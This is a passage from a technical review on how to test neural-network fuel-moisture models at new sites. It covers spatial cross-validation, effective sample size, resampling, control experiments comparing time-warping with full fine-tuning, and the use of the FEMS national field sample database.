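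*Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) defends spatial splits by distinguishing the accuracy of a map from the performance of a model on independent data. In *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) give a more practical answer, which is to make the distances between test and training points match the distances over which the model will have to predict. When they repeated and extended the Amazon simulation, this worked well except when the model had to predict for an entirely new region, where even the spatial methods underestimated the error.

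That exception matters for studies that report both random and spatial splits. *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) treats the two results as bounds on the true performance. This is reasonable within a well-sampled area, but both estimates can be too optimistic in a new region.

A test for fuel moisture should hold out whole sites at a range of distances from the adaptation sites, including some in other climates, because nearly all of the country is far from any one adaptation site. Ideally the test sites would be a random sample of the land that can burn. Agencies choose sites for their own reasons, so the experimenter should at least report results by region as well as the overall average.

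### How much the readings are worth

Hirschi's 100 training runs all share one set of test readings, and correlation between those readings makes them worth less than their number suggests. Suppose each reading's squared error has correlation ρ with the one before, ρ² with the one before that, and so on. The mean of n such values is about as precise as the mean of

n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones. The test on drier twigs had 247 readings. If ρ is 0.8, they are worth 247 × 0.2/1.8, or about 27. With roughly normal errors, an RMSE of 3.4 points then has a standard error of 0.46 points, compared with 0.15 if all 247 were independent. Time-warping led full fine-tuning by only 0.24 points on these readings. The uncertainty in that lead may be smaller than 0.46, because both methods faced the same weather, but the lead could still easily be due to chance.

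The 0.8 is an assumption. At 0.5, the readings would be equivalent to 82 independent ones, and at 0.9 to only 13. Anyone could calculate the real value, because Hirschi and colleagues have published the dowel readings, their code and the 100 pretrained networks.

With several test sites, the experimenter can estimate the uncertainty by resampling. They first average each method's squared errors over the training runs, then take the difference between two methods for every site and block of time. Next, they draw whole sites and whole blocks at random, with replacement, and recalculate the average difference. Repeating this thousands of times gives a range of plausible values. Each block has to be longer than errors typically persist, which could mean a few days for twigs and several months for 1,000-hour logs. All sites in a draw should use the same blocks, since a wet month can affect a whole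 region. The experimenter also needs to repeat the whole experiment with different adaptation sites, because Slapout may be an unusually good or bad place to learn from.

The number of sites usually matters more than the number of readings at each. Suppose time-warping's RMSE is 0.3 points lower on average, but its lead varies between sites with a standard deviation of 1 point. A test would need 44 sites to put the average lead two standard errors above zero, and nearly 90 to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Taking daily readings at five sites could not make up for having so few sites.

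### Controls that separate the explanations

If time-warping won at new sites, the theory about gates would be only one possible explanation. Fitting just two numbers might be enough to win, whichever biases they shift. Full fine-tuning might have lost because its learning rate was poor or because it distorted the location weights. Each control in the table tests one of these explanations or checks a baseline.

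| Control | Result to look for | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The same two fitted shifts, applied to randomly chosen biases | Matches time-warping at new sites | Fitting only two numbers explains the success, and the theory adds little |
| All 128 forget-gate and input-gate biases trained freely | Matches time-warping at new sites | Choosing the right parameters matters more than fitting only two numbers |
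| Full fine-tuning with a tuned learning rate and a distance penalty | Matches or beats time-warping at new sites | Careful training protects the network without a sparse change |
| Full fine-tuning with the location inputs frozen | Closes the gap between ordinary full fine-tuning and time-warping | The harm came from the location weights |
| Zero-shot use of the 10-hour network | Beats an adapted network at new sites | That adaptation did more harm than good away from its own site |
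| Time-warping with an output correction for sensor error | Removes full fine-tuning's lead on soaked twigs | The lead came from correcting the sensors, not from a better account of drying |

The opposite results would be just as informative. If shifting random biases did clearly worse than time-warping, that would be good evidence for the theory. If training the 128 biases freely did worse than fitting only two numbers, that restriction would be an important part of the method's success. If well-tuned full fine-tuning did better at new sites even after adapting at just one site, Hirschi's hypothesis would be wrong for this network.

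The random control groups should each have 64 biases, taken from the 177 outside the forget and input gates. More than one draw is needed, because a group that happens to include the final output bias can raise or lower every prediction directly. The learning rate and distance penalty also have to be chosen without the test sites. With a single adaptation site, they can only be chosen using later readings from that site, which may favour too large a change.

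The output correction is harder to design. It needs recent rainfall as an input, because the network's output barely distinguishes damp wood from soaked wood. One could fit the correction to the 10-hour dowels at Slapout, which are the same fuel class as the source data, and then apply it to the other sizes.

Sensors may also respond at a different speed from wood. *Evaluation of a 10-h fuel stick and a moisture meter* (Zhao, Yebra and colleagues, 2026) reports measured response times of about 20 hours for taking up moisture and 9 hours for drying, and concludes that the fuel stick may need calibration, especially in changing conditions. Time-warping might therefore be correcting the sensor's speed as well as adapting to a new size of wood. Fitting the two shifts to the 10-hour dowels would check this. If the sensors and dowels respond at the same speed, both shifts should be close to zero.

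### What the national field samples could show

The best existing data for a test at many sites are in the Fire Environment Mapping System (FEMS), run by US agencies. FEMS's *Field Samples User Guide* (2026) describes its field sample database as a national archive of measured moisture in live and dead fuels. It replaced the National Fuel Moisture Database in April 2024 and took over the older records, according to the National Wildfire Coordinating Group's web announcement *FEMS 2.0 is live!* (2024).

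Hirschi left these samples out because crews take them only about every two weeks, but proposes using them in future work to compare time-warping with the Nelson model across the country. That comparison would show how accurate time-warping is at new sites. It would also have to include the fine-tuned networks to test whether time-warping generalises better than fine-tuning.

The missing sampling times matter much more for some fuels than for others. In the time-lag model, if the equilibrium moisture rises and falls by A around its daily average in a smooth wave, the wood's moisture rises and falls by

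A/√(1 + (2πτ/24)²).

The table uses A = 5 percentage points. Its last column gives the share of a moisture gap that remains after two weeks, e^(−336/τ).

| Fuel | Daily swing either side of the average (points) | Gap left after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1-hour | 4.8 | 0% |
| 10-hour | 1.8 | 0% |
| 100-hour | 0.2 | 3% |
| 1,000-hour | 0.02 | 71% |

Not knowing the time of day could cause an error of nearly 10 points for a twig, but it hardly matters for larger wood, so FEMS is well suited to testing 100-hour fuel. Samples of that fuel taken two weeks apart are also nearly independent, considering only how long the wood retains the effects of past conditions, so a year's 26 samples could count as almost 26 independent ones. For 1,000-hour logs, if errors persist as long as moisture gaps do, 26 samples count as only about four independent ones.

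It helps that, apart from the soaked twigs, full fine-tuning had its clearest lead at Slapout on 100-hour fuel. A useful first test would apply the networks already adapted at Slapout, without further changes, to 100-hour samples from FEMS sites. If full fine-tuning kept its lead there, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. If the lead disappeared or reversed, the controls could help show why.

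FEMS data can't be used to measure how quickly a twig dries after a storm, because the next sample may be two weeks away. As at Slapout, crews don't sample in rain or just after it, so the data offer little evidence about the soaked fuel that time-warping predicted so badly. The samples are natural pieces of varying size and species, taken from the ground, where the soil affects their moisture. Differences between methods will therefore be harder to detect than with standard dowels, and a network may do worse simply because it was trained on dowels.

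For twigs, the experimenter could keep only the samples with a recorded time, or use other field studies. Crews in Hawaii took hourly samples for about four days at each of 15 sites, which would capture the daily cycle. But they sampled mostly grasses, and Hawaii is far outside the range of coordinates the source network was trained on.

### Varying the number of adaptation sites

A test of the linear model's prediction about the number of sites has to vary that number while keeping the total number of readings fixed. FEMS makes this possible for 100-hour fuel. A site sampled every two weeks provides about 104 readings in four years. The experimenter could adapt one set of networks on all 104 readings from one site, another on 26 readings from each of four sites, and a third on four readings from each of 26 sites. If the readings in each case are spread over the same four years, the three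 cases differ mainly in the number of sites.

Each version needs many different choices of sites, and all the networks should be tested on the same test sites in later years. Plotting each method's error against the number of adaptation sites would show whether and where the ranking changes. If full fine-tuning became more accurate than time-warping at four sites, a small field campaign would be enough to make it the better choice. If it were still less accurate at 26, time-warping would be more useful for fuels that few crews measure.

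A second version should keep the number of readings per site constant, so the total grows with each new site, as it would for an agency expanding its sampling. This would probably favour full fine-tuning sooner, since the extra readings also reduce overfitting to noise. Comparing the two versions would show how much of the improvement comes from more data and how much from more places.
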